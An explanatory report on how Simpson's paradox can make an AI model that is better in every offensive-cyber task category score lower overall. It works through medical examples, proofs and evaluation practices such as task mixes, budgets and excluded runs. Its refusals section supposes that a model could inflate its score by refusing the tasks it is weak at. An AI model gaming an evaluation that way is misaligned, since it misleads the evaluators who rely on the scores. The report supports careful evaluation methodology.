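# Simpson's paradox in combined AI cyber scores: when a model that is better in every category scores lower overall

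## What is Simpson's paradox, and what is a combined cyber score?

Simpson's paradox is a statistical effect in which one side of a comparison does better in every subgroup of the data but does no better, or does worse, once the subgroups are merged. It can affect reports on the offensive cyber skills of AI systems, meaning their ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software and networks, because these reports often combine results on several kinds of task into one score. A model can beat another on every kind of task and still get the lower combined score. This cannot happen when both models attempt the same tasks and the score is an average with the same fixed weights for both. It can happen when the models attempt different mixes of tasks, when a report leaves out tasks that a model refused or did not finish, or when the score comes from certain kinds of fitted curve.

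### The kidney-stone data

The best-known real example comes from medicine. Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, compared several treatments in 1,052 patients with kidney stones. One group of 350 had open surgery (treatment A), and another group of 350 had percutaneous nephrolithotomy (treatment B), which Bottou (2018), in *Confounding*, describes as a form of keyhole surgery. The surgeon removes the stone through a small cut with a telescopic instrument. A treatment counted as a success if the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm after three months. Overall, A succeeded in 273 patients (78%) and B in 289 (83%). B also cost the health service about half as much (£1,861 against £3,500), so these figures seem to favour B.

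Stone size changes the picture. Bonovas and Piovani (2023), in *Simpson’s Paradox in Clinical Research*, give the same results split at a diameter of 2 cm:

| | Treatment A (open surgery) | Treatment B (keyhole surgery) |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A's success rate is 6 points higher than B's on small stones and 4 points higher on large ones, but 5 points lower overall. This happens because A was used mostly on large stones, which are harder to clear, and B mostly on small ones. Of A's 350 patients, 263 (75%) had large stones, compared with 80 of B's 350 (23%). Across both treatments, the success rate was 88% for small stones and 72% for large ones (Nickerson and Brown, 2019, *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is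 neither*). That 16-point difference is much larger than the difference between the treatments at either size, so A's harder cases pulled its overall rate below B's.

It helps to write each overall rate as a weighted average of the two subgroup rates, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) does for a similar example. The weights are the shares of small and large stones among the patients who had that treatment:

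- A: 0.249 × 93.1% + 0.751 × 73.0% = 78.0%
- B: 0.771 × 86.7% + 0.229 × 68.8% = 82.6%

Treatment A has a higher success rate than treatment B for both stone sizes. But three quarters of A's cases involved the stone size that is harder to treat, while three quarters of B's involved the easier one. The overall comparison therefore mixes up how well the treatments work with how hard the cases were. In a cyber evaluation, the models correspond to the treatments and the kinds of task correspond to the stone sizes.

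Simpson's paradox can also occur with more than two subgroups. Nickerson and Brown mention a comparison of two American airlines in which Alaska Airlines had the better punctuality record in each of five cities, but America West had the better record overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a larger share of people with confirmed cases died in Italy than in China, although the share was larger in China within every age group.

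Karl Pearson and co-authors touched on something like Simpson's paradox in 1899. Yule, in *Notes on the Theory of Association of Attributes in Statistics* (1903), advised statisticians to re-examine any association between two attributes within the groups defined by a third. For example, some people argued that vaccination only seemed to protect against smallpox because vaccinated people lived in more sanitary conditions. Yule answered that one could test this by looking only at people in sanitary conditions, or only at people in unsanitary ones. Simpson (1951), in *The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables*, gave an example in which a treatment helped both men (8 of 13 treated men survived, against 4 of 7 untreated) and women (12 of 27 against 2 of 5), yet exactly half of the treated and half of the untreated survived overall. Simpson also applied the same numbers to a pack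 of playing cards that a baby had partly dirtied, and judged the merged table to be the sensible one in that case, so one cannot tell from the numbers alone which table to believe. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, points out that in all three papers an association vanishes but does not change sign. Pearl traces the first true reversal to an exercise for logic students by Cohen and Nagel in 1934, and the word "paradox" to a 1972 paper in which the statistician Colin Blyth also worked out how extreme the reversal can get.

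### How a cyber evaluation works

A cyber evaluation gives an AI model a series of tasks in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment meant to keep the model away from real systems. The model usually works as an agent, issuing commands, reading the output and choosing its next step until it solves the task or reaches a limit on time, steps or text.

Many of the tasks come from capture-the-flag competitions or imitate them. Schachner and Wachter (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, describe these contests as a common way to teach security and spot talent. The organisers hide a "flag" in each challenge, a secret string that a player should be able to obtain only by solving the problem. Players prove they have succeeded by submitting the flag, so a simple program can mark their answers. One beginners' challenge in Schachner and Wachter's study is a small calorie-counting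 program that reveals its flag when the count reaches 1337.

Organisers sort the challenges into categories of similar tasks. In binary analysis tasks, a model has to work out what a compiled program does without its source code, and often find a flaw in it. In web exploitation tasks, the model has to find a weakness in a website or web application and prove that it gives access to something private. In reconnaissance tasks, the model has to find out which machines and services are on an unfamiliar network and what information they reveal about themselves. Cryptography and forensics (reconstructing what happened on a computer from the traces left behind) are also common categories.

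Some categories may be harder than others. Schachner and Wachter had a student with no hacking experience try five challenges from an Austrian national contest with the help of an AI tool. The web challenge was labelled "easy", the cryptography challenge "medium" and the reverse-engineering challenge, a form of binary analysis, "hard". Five challenges are too few to show that binary analysis is harder in general, and the study was about a human learner, not models on their own. Still, a difference in difficulty between categories would matter in the same way that stone size did in the hospital data. The mix of tasks affects a model's overall success rate only if its success rate differs between categories.

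An *attempt* here is one run of a model on one task, ending in success or failure. Schachner and Wachter instead use the word for each unsuccessful strategy within a single challenge, which gives much larger counts. The *success rate* is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. One model is *better in every category* than another if it has a higher success rate in each category.

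The same model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, so evaluators often make several attempts at each task. Some then report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a one-in-five chance on each attempt has a pass@1 of 20%, a pass@5 of 67% and a pass@10 of 89%. In practice nobody knows p. An evaluator who has made n attempts at a task and seen c successes can ask instead what share of all the possible sets of k attempts, drawn from those n, would contain at least one success:

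pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Two successes in ten attempts give an estimated pass@5 of 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting 2/10 into the first formula instead gives 67%, and this shortcut gives too low a figure on average.

Pass@k, averaged over a set of tasks, can rank two models differently from the plain success rate. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each of ten tasks, while another always solves six of them and never solves the other four. Their success rates are 50% and 60%, but their pass@5 scores are 97% and 60%, because retrying helps only the first model. This is a separate effect from Simpson's paradox, since both models faced the same ten tasks, but it means that comparing one model's pass@1 with another's pass@5 is of little use.

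### Pooled rate and category average

A *combined score* is any single number made from results in several categories or several benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Some combined scores come from a statistical model fitted to many results at once. The two simplest need only division. Take these invented results for one model:

| Category | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
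| Binary analysis | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Web exploitation | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| Reconnaissance | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Total | 100 | 74 | |

The *task mix* is the share of the model's attempts in each category, here 10% binary analysis, 30% web exploitation and 60% reconnaissance. The *pooled rate* is all successes divided by all attempts, here 74 out of 100, or 74%. The *category average* is the plain mean of the three categories' success rates, here (20% + 60% + 90%) / 3, or about 57%.

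Both figures describe the same model on the same hundred attempts. They differ because the pooled rate weights each category's rate by its share of the tasks: 0.1 × 20% + 0.3 × 60% + 0.6 × 90% = 74%. Adding more reconnaissance tasks of the same difficulty would raise this model's pooled rate even if the model stayed the same, but the category average would not change, apart from chance variation.

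In *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe the same gap in the training of language models, where developers may improve an average of scores on single examples while the measure they care about is a ratio of totals. In the terms used here, they say the two figures agree if every category has the same number of attempts, or if the model has the same success rate in every category.

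A short formula covers both conditions. Let n be the number of attempts in a category and r the success rate there. Then

pooled rate − category average = Cov(n, r) / (mean of n)

Cov(n, r), the covariance, is the average of (n − mean n) × (r − mean r) over the categories. It is positive when the model tends to do better in categories with more attempts, negative when it tends to do worse in them, and zero if either n or r is the same in every category. In the table, the covariance is 5.78 and the mean number of attempts is 33.3. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.17, which is the 17-point difference between 57% and 74%.

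Applying the same calculation to the hospital data, with equal weight for small and large stones, gives 83% for treatment A and 78% for treatment B, almost exactly the reverse of the pooled figures. Both treatments now have the same weights, so the one with the higher rate for each stone size must have the higher average. Equal weights also fit these patients, since 357 of the 700, or 51%, had small stones. A cyber evaluation has no natural population of tasks to check the weights against, and giving a third of the weight each to binary analysis, web exploitation and reconnaissance may reflect little more than how someone chose to sort the tasks.

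## Can a model that is better in every category score lower overall?

A model that is better in every category can score much lower overall if the score is a pooled rate and the two models' task mixes differ. This cannot happen if the score is an average of the category scores with the same weights for both models.

### Why equal weights rule out a reversal

Call the models A and B. Write a₁, a₂ and so on for A's success rates in the categories, and b₁, b₂ and so on for B's. Give the categories weights w₁, w₂ and so on, which add up to 1 and are never negative. The combined scores are then

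score of A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

score of B = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + …

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

score of A − score of B = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + …

If A is better in every category, every bracket is positive. No weight is negative and at least one is positive, so the sum is positive and A has the higher overall score. The overall gap is a weighted average of the category gaps, so it lies between the smallest and largest of them. If A ties with B in some categories and leads in the rest, it cannot score lower overall, and it scores higher if it leads in at least one category with positive weight.

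The category average always meets this condition. The pooled rate meets it when both models have the same task mix, even if one model makes more attempts. For example, an evaluator could run one model once on each task and the other ten times, and each category's share of attempts would be the same for both. *Simpson's Paradox and Collapsibility* (2014) credits Blyth with this explanation of the paradox, in the language of probability. If an attempt's category is independent of which model made it, the weights are equal, and a model that is better in every category also scores higher overall. Nehmiz (2016), in *A Bayes view on Simpson's paradox*, adds that random assignment achieves this independence in large samples. An evaluator who cannot run both models on every task could therefore draw a random set of tasks for each. With only a few dozen tasks, though, the mixes could still differ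 by chance.

Equal weights keep the better model ahead overall, but by some measures its overall lead can be smaller than its lead in any category. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the odds ratio, which is one model's odds of success (successes divided by failures) divided by the other's. Suppose each model's attempts are split evenly between two categories. Model A succeeds on 90% of attempts in the first and 50% in the second, while model B succeeds on 50% and 10%. The odds ratio is 9 in both categories. Overall, A succeeds on 70% and B on 30%, which gives an odds ratio of about 5.4.

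### Geometric means and average ranks

The same reasoning covers any combined score that goes up whenever a category's success rate goes up, provided that the score uses the same formula for both models and depends on nothing except the category rates. The geometric mean is one example. With the same weights as before, it is

a₁^w₁ × a₂^w₂ × …

and its logarithm is w₁ log a₁ + w₂ log a₂ + …. A higher rate has a higher logarithm, so the earlier proof applies to the logarithms. A rate of zero needs separate treatment, because it makes the whole product zero. If B has a zero somewhere and A is better in every category, B's score is zero and A's is above zero, so the order holds. If both models fail every task in one category, however, both scores are zero and A's lead elsewhere disappears.

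*Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) compares several such formulas for combining the benefits that different parties get from a decision. The arithmetic mean rises whenever one party gains and nobody loses, and so does the product if all the values are positive. The minimum may not change, because it depends only on the worst-off party. Similarly, if a cyber score were a model's worst category rate, a model that is better in every category could not score lower, but two models that tie in their worst category would get the same score even if they differed in every other category.

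The paper also lists Jain's index, a measure of how evenly values are spread, among the formulas that fail this test. The index is the square of the sum of the values, divided by the number of values times the sum of their squares. A model with success rates of 90%, 60% and 20% has an index of 0.80, while a model with 10% in all three categories has the maximum of 1. A combined score that rewards evenness strongly enough can therefore produce a reversal even when both models attempted the same tasks.

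Average rank cannot produce this reversal if models are ranked within each category. Suppose an evaluator ranks all the tested models by success rate in web exploitation, then in binary analysis and so on, and averages each model's ranks. If A is better than B in every category, A ranks above B each time, whatever other models are in the list, so its average rank is better too. The same is true of the mean win rate, which is the share of rival models that a model beats, averaged over the categories. In each category, A beats B and every model that B beats, so A has the higher win rate. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) discusses this measure in terms of social choice theory, which studies how to combine many rankings into one.

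Ranking models on each task and averaging the ranks is less safe. Suppose a category has three tasks, and A solves them on 50%, 50% and 100% of its attempts, while B solves them on 60%, 60% and 0%. A's success rate in the category is 67% and B's is 40%, but B ranks first on two of the tasks. If every category looked like this, A would be better in every category and B would have the better average rank. This reversal cannot happen when each task has a single result, solved or failed, and tied models share the average of their places. The models that solved a task are then always ahead of those that failed it by half the number of models in the ranking, so a model that solves more tasks has a better average rank.

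Merging the results before ranking them can also reverse the ranks. Suppose two models make three attempts in each of two categories. Each attempt earns points, and the highest score is ranked 1, so a lower sum of ranks is better.

| | A's points | B's points | A's rank sum | B's rank sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 100, 30, 20 | 60, 55, 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Category 2 | 50, 44, 42 | 48, 46, 40 | 10 | 11 |
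| Merged list | all six | all six | 41 | 37 |

A has more points and the better rank sum in both categories, but B has the better rank sum in the merged list. All category 2 results fall between 55 and 30 points, so in the merged list they push down two of A's category 1 results but only one of B's. Boudreau, Ehrlich and Sanders (2020), in *Prevalence of Simpson’s Paradox in Nonparametric Statistical Analysis*, used a computer to count such reversals. They took every possible order of results for two groups of up to seven and merged it in every possible way with a second list in the same order. Across all starting orders, at most 1.8% of the mergers produced a reversal, but for the starting order most prone to reversal, 22% did.

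### A reversal with unequal task mixes

For success rates, a reversal needs different weights for the two models. In this invented example, each model makes 350 attempts:

| Category | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 160 of 200 (80%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Web exploitation | 50 of 100 (50%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Binary analysis | 5 of 50 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Pooled | 215 of 350 (61.4%) | 145 of 350 (41.4%) |

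New scores 10 points higher than Old in every category, but its pooled rate is 20 points lower. This happens because Old made 57% of its attempts in reconnaissance, the easiest category for both models, while New made 57% of its attempts in binary analysis, the hardest. Averaging the category rates gives 46.7% for Old and 56.7% for New, which preserves the 10-point lead, consistent with the proof.

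If New had faced Old's task mix, it would have succeeded on 180 + 60 + 10 = 250 of 350 attempts, or 71.4%. The 20-point deficit is therefore the sum of a 10-point gain from being the better model and a 30-point loss from facing harder tasks. (Statisticians can correct for the mix by a calculation of this kind.)

The mixes need not differ this much. Old's mix is 200 reconnaissance, 100 web and 50 binary analysis attempts. If New's mix has 50 fewer reconnaissance attempts and 50 more binary analysis attempts, New succeeds on 135 + 60 + 20 = 215, the same number as Old. Moving one seventh of the attempts cancels a 10-point lead in every category, and moving any more from reconnaissance to binary analysis puts New behind.

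### The exact condition for a reversal

Suppose model A has a higher success rate than model B in every category. Some pair of different task mixes would give A the lower pooled rate if and only if A's lowest category rate is below B's highest.

As a weighted average of the category rates, a pooled rate cannot be lower than the lowest of them or higher than the highest. Suppose first that A's lowest rate is at least as high as B's highest. Then

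A's pooled rate ≥ A's lowest rate ≥ B's highest rate ≥ B's pooled rate

and no choice of mixes can put A behind. Now suppose that A's lowest rate is below B's highest. Let A make nearly all of its attempts in the category where it does worst, and let B make nearly all of its attempts in the category where it does best, with a few attempts left over for every other category. As those leftover shares shrink, A's pooled rate approaches its lowest category rate and B's approaches its highest. At some point A's pooled rate must be the lower one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the same condition for medical data and credits the second half to a 1991 paper by Mittal.

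New's lowest rate is 20% and Old's highest is 80%, so many task mixes can reverse the order. Old will score higher overall whenever New makes at least 70% of its attempts in binary analysis and Old makes at least 70% in reconnaissance. New would then score at most 41%, with all its other attempts in reconnaissance, and Old would score at least 59%, with all its other attempts in binary analysis. But if New's rates were 95%, 90% and 85%, its lowest would be above Old's highest, and no task mixes could reverse the order.

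When A leads by the same number of points in every category, a reversal is possible if the difference between B's best and worst categories is larger than A's lead. Old's rates span 70 points and New leads by 10, so a reversal is possible. When categories differ greatly in difficulty, the overall scores can therefore reverse unless one model is far ahead.

The condition covers only whether some pair of task mixes could produce a reversal. Whether one occurs in a particular report depends on the mixes the models actually faced. With only two categories, a reversal requires the better model to have made a larger share of its attempts in the harder one, just as a larger share of treatment A's cases were large kidney stones. If the better model had the larger share of easy tasks, the difference in mixes would exaggerate its lead.

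### A test on published results

In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) report success rates by category for three models on NYU CTF Bench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges from competitions between 2017 and 2023. They kept 180 of its 210 tasks, leaving out some they could not repair and some they had used during development. They ran each model in two agent programs, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER. The rates are pass@3 scores, with a budget of about $3 per attempt.

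The table compares two of the models, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both using EnIGMA. Both are old and far behind current models, but the paper gives a full breakdown of their results by category. It reports only percentages, and just one sensible set of task counts fits them, for a total of 180 tasks. "Pwn" is the competitors' word for taking control of a program through a flaw in it. Both pwn and reversing belong to binary analysis.

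| Category | Tasks | GPT-4.1 solved | Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pwn | 34 | 4 (11.8%) | 3 (8.8%) |
| Web | 15 | 3 (20.0%) | 2 (13.3%) |
| Cryptography | 50 | 8 (16.0%) | 4 (8.0%) |
| Reversing | 47 | 11 (23.4%) | 9 (19.1%) |
| Forensics | 14 | 1 (7.1%) | 1 (7.1%) |
| Miscellaneous | 20 | 8 (40.0%) | 4 (20.0%) |
| All | 180 | 35 (19.4%) | 23 (12.8%) |

GPT-4.1 beats Claude in five categories and ties it in forensics. Because both models faced the same 180 tasks, GPT-4.1 had to lead overall, and it solved 35 tasks to Claude's 23. (Elsewhere the paper gives Claude's overall rate as 12.22%, which would be 22 tasks, but GPT-4.1 leads either way.) The three models and two agent programs make six combinations, which can be paired in fifteen ways. In six of those pairs, one combination is at least as good as the other in every category, and each time it also has the higher total.

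The small counts limit what the table can show about the models. One more solved forensics task would have put Claude ahead in that category, and Lee and colleagues could not repeat their runs often enough to give reliable margins of error. Some solutions may also have been in the models' training data, since write-ups of many of these challenges are public. The arithmetic still holds for the observed rates, whatever produced them.

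Unequal mixes of tasks could have reversed this result, because GPT-4.1's lowest rate (7.1%, in forensics) is below Claude's highest (20%, in the miscellaneous category). If an evaluator had given GPT-4.1 only the pwn, cryptography and forensics tasks, which were the three hardest categories on average across all six combinations, and had given Claude only the other three, GPT-4.1 would have solved 13 of 98 tasks (13.3%) and Claude 15 of 82 (18.3%). The order can reverse even if both models attempt every category. If the proportions within the harder and easier groups stay the same, it reverses when harder tasks make up 79% of GPT-4.1's mix and 21% of Claude's. In the actual benchmark they make up 54% for both, so it would take a large imbalance to cancel GPT-4.1's lead.

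A smaller mistake, comparing results from different benchmarks, could have the same effect. Lee and colleagues also ran the models on new challenges from five live competitions in 2025. With EnIGMA, GPT-4.1 solved 9.7% of those challenges and Claude solved 5.1%. GPT-4.1 was also ahead on NYU CTF Bench. But a reader who had only GPT-4.1's 9.7% from the live competitions and Claude's 12.8% from NYU CTF Bench might conclude that Claude was better at hacking.

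Even when two systems are tested on the same tasks, their category weights can differ if the score counts each attempt separately. The logs from NYU CTF Bench contain 1,455 attempts with EnIGMA and 1,569 with D-CIPHER, although both programs used the same three models on the same tasks. The published rates avoid this problem because they count each task once, however many attempts it took.

### How often do reversals occur in random tables?

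In 2009, the statisticians Pavlides and Perlman worked out how often Simpson's paradox would occur in random data. *Correlation and Simpson Conversion in 2×2×2 Contingency Tables* (Linusson and Stamps, 2018) describes their set-up, which in this report's terms is a table of eight cells for two models, two categories and two outcomes. Each cell gets a random share of all the attempts, with every possible set of eight shares equally likely. The probability of a reversal is exactly 1 in 60, or about 1.7%. Pavlides and Perlman found this figure by simulation, and their paper includes a proof by Hadjicostas.

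That figure counts all random tables, including those where each model leads in one category. By symmetry, the same model leads in both categories in half of the tables. So when one model is better in both, the chance that its pooled rate is lower is 1 in 30, or 3.3%.

Neither number is a good guide to real cyber evaluations. The probability of a reversal is zero if both models attempt the same tasks equally often, and it can be much higher than 1 in 30 if their task mixes differ a lot. Knaeble and Chan (2018), in *Odds are the sign is right*, simulated more than 30,000 random tables of the same kind and sorted them by how strongly category was related to model and to success. One of their tests multiplies the correlation between model and category, which reflects how far the task mixes differ, by the correlation between category and success, which reflects how far the categories differ in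 difficulty. A full reversal occurred in 20% of the tables where this product was larger than the pooled correlation between model and success, and in none of the others.

Suppose we keep the Old and New models' success rates fixed and draw a task mix for each at random, with every possible mix equally likely. New then has the lower pooled rate in about 32% of cases, although it is 10 points better in every category. The chance is high because the categories differ so much in difficulty. In a fully random table, the difficulty of the categories and the size of a model's lead are also random.

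Real data often have a structure that makes a reversal more likely than in a random table. Linusson and Stamps give the example of the House of Representatives vote on the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Among northern members, 95% of Democrats and 85% of Republicans voted for it. Among southern members, 9% of Democrats and none of the Republicans did. Yet overall, 80% of Republicans voted for the act, compared with 63% of Democrats. Southerners made up 37% of the Democrats who voted and 6% of the Republicans. Region strongly affected the vote and, for historical reasons, was closely tied to party.

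How often the reversal occurs also depends on how the analyst groups the data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that researchers can often divide the same data in many ways, which makes a single base rate hard to apply. An evaluator could sort cyber tasks by skill, difficulty or competition year, and a model that is better in every category under one grouping may not be under another.

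## Why would two models face different mixes of cyber tasks?

Two models can face different mixes of tasks even when a report lists their scores under the same benchmark name. Evaluators revise their tests between model releases, replace easy tasks with harder ones, run only part of a benchmark, and give some models more attempts or money than others. They may also leave out runs that crashed or that the model refused. Published cyber evaluations include most of these practices, but there seems to be no documented case of them causing a full reversal.

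### Revised test suites

AI developers usually publish cyber results in a system card, the safety report released with a new model. If a developer changes its tests between two models, their system cards describe different tasks. An appendix to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists about fifteen cyber benchmarks that the research group merged into one index, with notes on how each lab ran them. One is OpenAI's set of capture-the-flag challenges, a filtered part of NYU CTF Bench. OpenAI ran an "original" setup on o3 and earlier models, and a "refactored" setup on GPT-5 and later models. Epoch AI kept the two sets of results separate. If o3 and GPT-5 get different scores, readers can't tell from those scores alone how much of the difference comes from the setup rather than the models.

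A new version of a benchmark can also contain different tasks. ExploitBench originally tested whether models could exploit 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, a JavaScript engine. A later version uses vulnerabilities from the previous three months, because the original no longer separated the best models. Noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the OpenAI model scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the rebuilt version. If a table listed the 39.0% as an ExploitBench score without giving the version, an older model that scored 60% on the original would look stronger than GPT-6 Astra.

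### Harder tasks for stronger models

Evaluators have good reason to replace old tasks when several models score close to the maximum, because the benchmark is then "saturated" and can no longer show which model is better. Epoch AI found that many of the benchmarks first used to compare OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview were saturated, and that newer tests revealed a large gap between the two models in their ability to develop exploits. Saturation can happen quickly. David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said the firm's AI agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks (Constantin, 2026, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*).

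The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has been adding harder tests since April 2026. That month it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. AISI then built a series of harder cyber ranges, simulated networks for a model to break into. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

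These three models faced the same range, so their results on it are comparable. Averaging each model's results over whichever ranges it has attempted would be misleading, because GPT-5.6 Sol's average would include a zero from a test that AISI has not reported for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI says it expects to test other developers' models in future.

Retiring easy tasks can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a suite has 100 easy and 100 hard tasks, and the Old model solves 95 easy ones and 10 hard ones. Its pooled rate is 105 of 200, or 52.5%. Before testing the New model, the evaluator drops 80 easy tasks because they are no longer informative. New solves all 20 remaining easy tasks and 30 of the hard ones, which is 50 of 120, or 41.7%. New is better in both categories (100% against 95%, and 30% against 10%), but its pooled rate is almost 11 points lower. The evaluator could avoid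 this by rescoring Old on the remaining 120 tasks.

### Running part of a benchmark

Evaluators often run only some of a benchmark's tasks. CVE-Bench has 40 web applications with known vulnerabilities, but Epoch AI notes that OpenAI runs only 34 of them. If a model succeeds on 80% of those 34, its success rate on all 40 could be anywhere from 68%, if it fails on the other six, to 83%, if it succeeds on all six. This uncertainty matters when comparing OpenAI's figure with another group's result on the full set. Epoch AI avoided the problem by taking its CVE-Bench results only from OpenAI's system cards.

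Sometimes two models face different tasks for practical reasons. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports that it and AISI ran only a "selective set of cyber evaluations" on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, because of how the model was hosted. An overall score for Kimi K3 would therefore rest on fewer tests than the scores of models that took all of them.

How much a subset can move a score depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. In CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 historical vulnerabilities, a model has to write an input that makes a vulnerable program crash. The agents tested in *CyberGym* (2025) succeeded on only about 10% of the tasks whose reference solution was longer than 100 bytes. Such tasks made up 65.7% of the benchmark, and the agents did best on those with the shortest solutions. A subset with too many short ones would have flattered them. (Current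 models do far better. Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated.)

But a carefully chosen subset can give nearly the same score as the full benchmark. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) compared four models' success rates on 200 chosen CyberGym tasks with their rates on all 1,507, and found differences of less than about one percentage point. For a model that solves half the tasks, a random sample of 200 would typically be off by about 3 points, so the choice of tasks seems to have worked well, at least for these four models. A model with unusual strengths could still do better or worse on the subset than on the full benchmark.

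Even an unrepresentative subset cannot cause a reversal if both models run all of it, since their task mixes are then the same.

### Unequal attempts and budgets

Labs also differ in how many attempts they allow. Most of the results in Epoch AI's appendix are pass@1 scores, which allow one attempt per task, but Anthropic's SCONE-Bench, a test of exploiting financial programs on the Ethereum blockchain, uses pass@8. OpenAI uses pass@12 for its capture-the-flag challenges and pass@16 for its cyber ranges. A model with a one-in-five chance of success on each attempt would score 83% at pass@8 and 97% at pass@16, so a plain average favours whichever model has more results that allow many attempts.

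The budget for a run can matter as much as the number of attempts. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran several models on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges from professional competitions, with a cost limit on each run. They then used the same runs to work out how the models would have done with a limit of $0.80.

| Model | $0.80 limit | $2.10 limit |
|---|---|---|
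| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% |

DeepSeek leads by 20.5 points when both models have a $0.80 limit and by 11.9 points when both have a $2.10 limit. If an evaluator had given DeepSeek $0.80 and Claude $2.10, DeepSeek would have led by 1.7 points.

A budget changes how well each model does on the same tasks, which is a different problem from an unequal task mix. It can also change the mix if it covers the whole suite and the evaluator ignores tasks that a model never reached. Suppose a suite starts with 60 easy tasks and ends with 40 hard ones. Old runs out of money after 70 tasks, having solved 48 of the 60 easy ones (80%) and 1 of 10 hard ones (10%). New spends less per task and finishes the suite, solving 54 easy tasks (90%) and 8 hard ones (20%). Overall, Old solved 49 of the 70 tasks it reached (70%), while New solved 62 of 100 (62%). New scores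 lower because its efficiency let it reach more of the hard tasks.

Retrying failed tasks also changes the mix, because hard tasks then get more attempts than easy ones. This matters less if both models get the same tasks and the same retry limit, and the evaluator stops retrying a task once it is solved. The model that is more likely to solve each task should then have more successes and fewer attempts on average, so its pooled success rate should still be higher.

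### Crashes and time limits

Sometimes a technical fault ends a run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem halted GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run on Zero Energy, so AISI's phrase "every completed run" refers to 11 of 11 runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Counting the halted run as a failure would give GPT-6 Astra 92%. Leaving it out seems reasonable, since the model didn't cause the fault and both models were attempting the same range.

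Kassianik and colleagues made the opposite choice for MiniMax M3, another model in their study. Connection errors with the model's provider ended six of its 117 Cybench runs. They counted all six as failures because they wanted to measure the model together with its provider, as a customer would experience it. MiniMax M3 scored 76.5%, and would have scored about 81% without those runs.

Excluding runs that hit a time limit is riskier than excluding runs lost to random faults, because hard tasks tend to take longer. In the CyberGym experiments, agents failed more often as they approached the limit of 80 to 100 steps. Leaving out runs that hit the limit would mostly remove failures, probably on harder tasks, and would remove more of them from a slow model than from a fast one. Kassianik and colleagues avoided this by counting runs that went over budget as failures.

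A comparison can also leave out a whole test because of how its results were reported. On Cooling Tower, another AISI range, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model succeeded. Epoch AI could not include this result, on which Mythos Preview was clearly ahead, in its index. The index uses the average number of steps completed, and AISI had not published that figure for Mythos Preview on this range.

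### Refusals

Many AI models refuse some requests for help with hacking. If an evaluator leaves refused tasks out of the score, a model can raise its score by refusing tasks it is bad at. For example, if Old and New each receive 100 tasks in each of three categories, and Old refuses 80 of the binary analysis tasks, only the remaining 20 count toward Old's score.

| Category | Old model | New model |
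|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 80 of 100 (80%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Web exploitation | 50 of 100 (50%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Binary analysis | 2 of 20 (10%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Pooled, without refusals | 132 of 220 (60.0%) | 170 of 300 (56.7%) |

New is 10 points better in every category but 3.3 points behind overall, because binary analysis makes up a third of New's attempts and only 9% of Old's. If the evaluator counts refusals as failures, Old succeeds on 132 of 300 tasks, or 44.0%, and New is ahead overall.

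Old has to refuse many tasks to overtake New, and most of them have to be hard. If Old solves 10% of whatever binary tasks it attempts, it has to refuse at least 65 of the 100. If it refused the same share of tasks in every category and kept the same success rates on the rest, its pooled rate would be 46.7% however many it refused.

Refusals on this scale do occur. Kassianik and colleagues ran most models three times on each of 39 Cybench challenges, for 117 runs per model. They classed a failed run as a refusal if the model's last message matched a list of refusal phrases or if the provider's content filter was triggered. Their published scores count refusals as failures. The last column below excludes refusals.

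| Model | Refusals | Solved | Refusals as failures | Refusals left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 110 | 94% | 100% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 0 | 101 | 86% | 86% |
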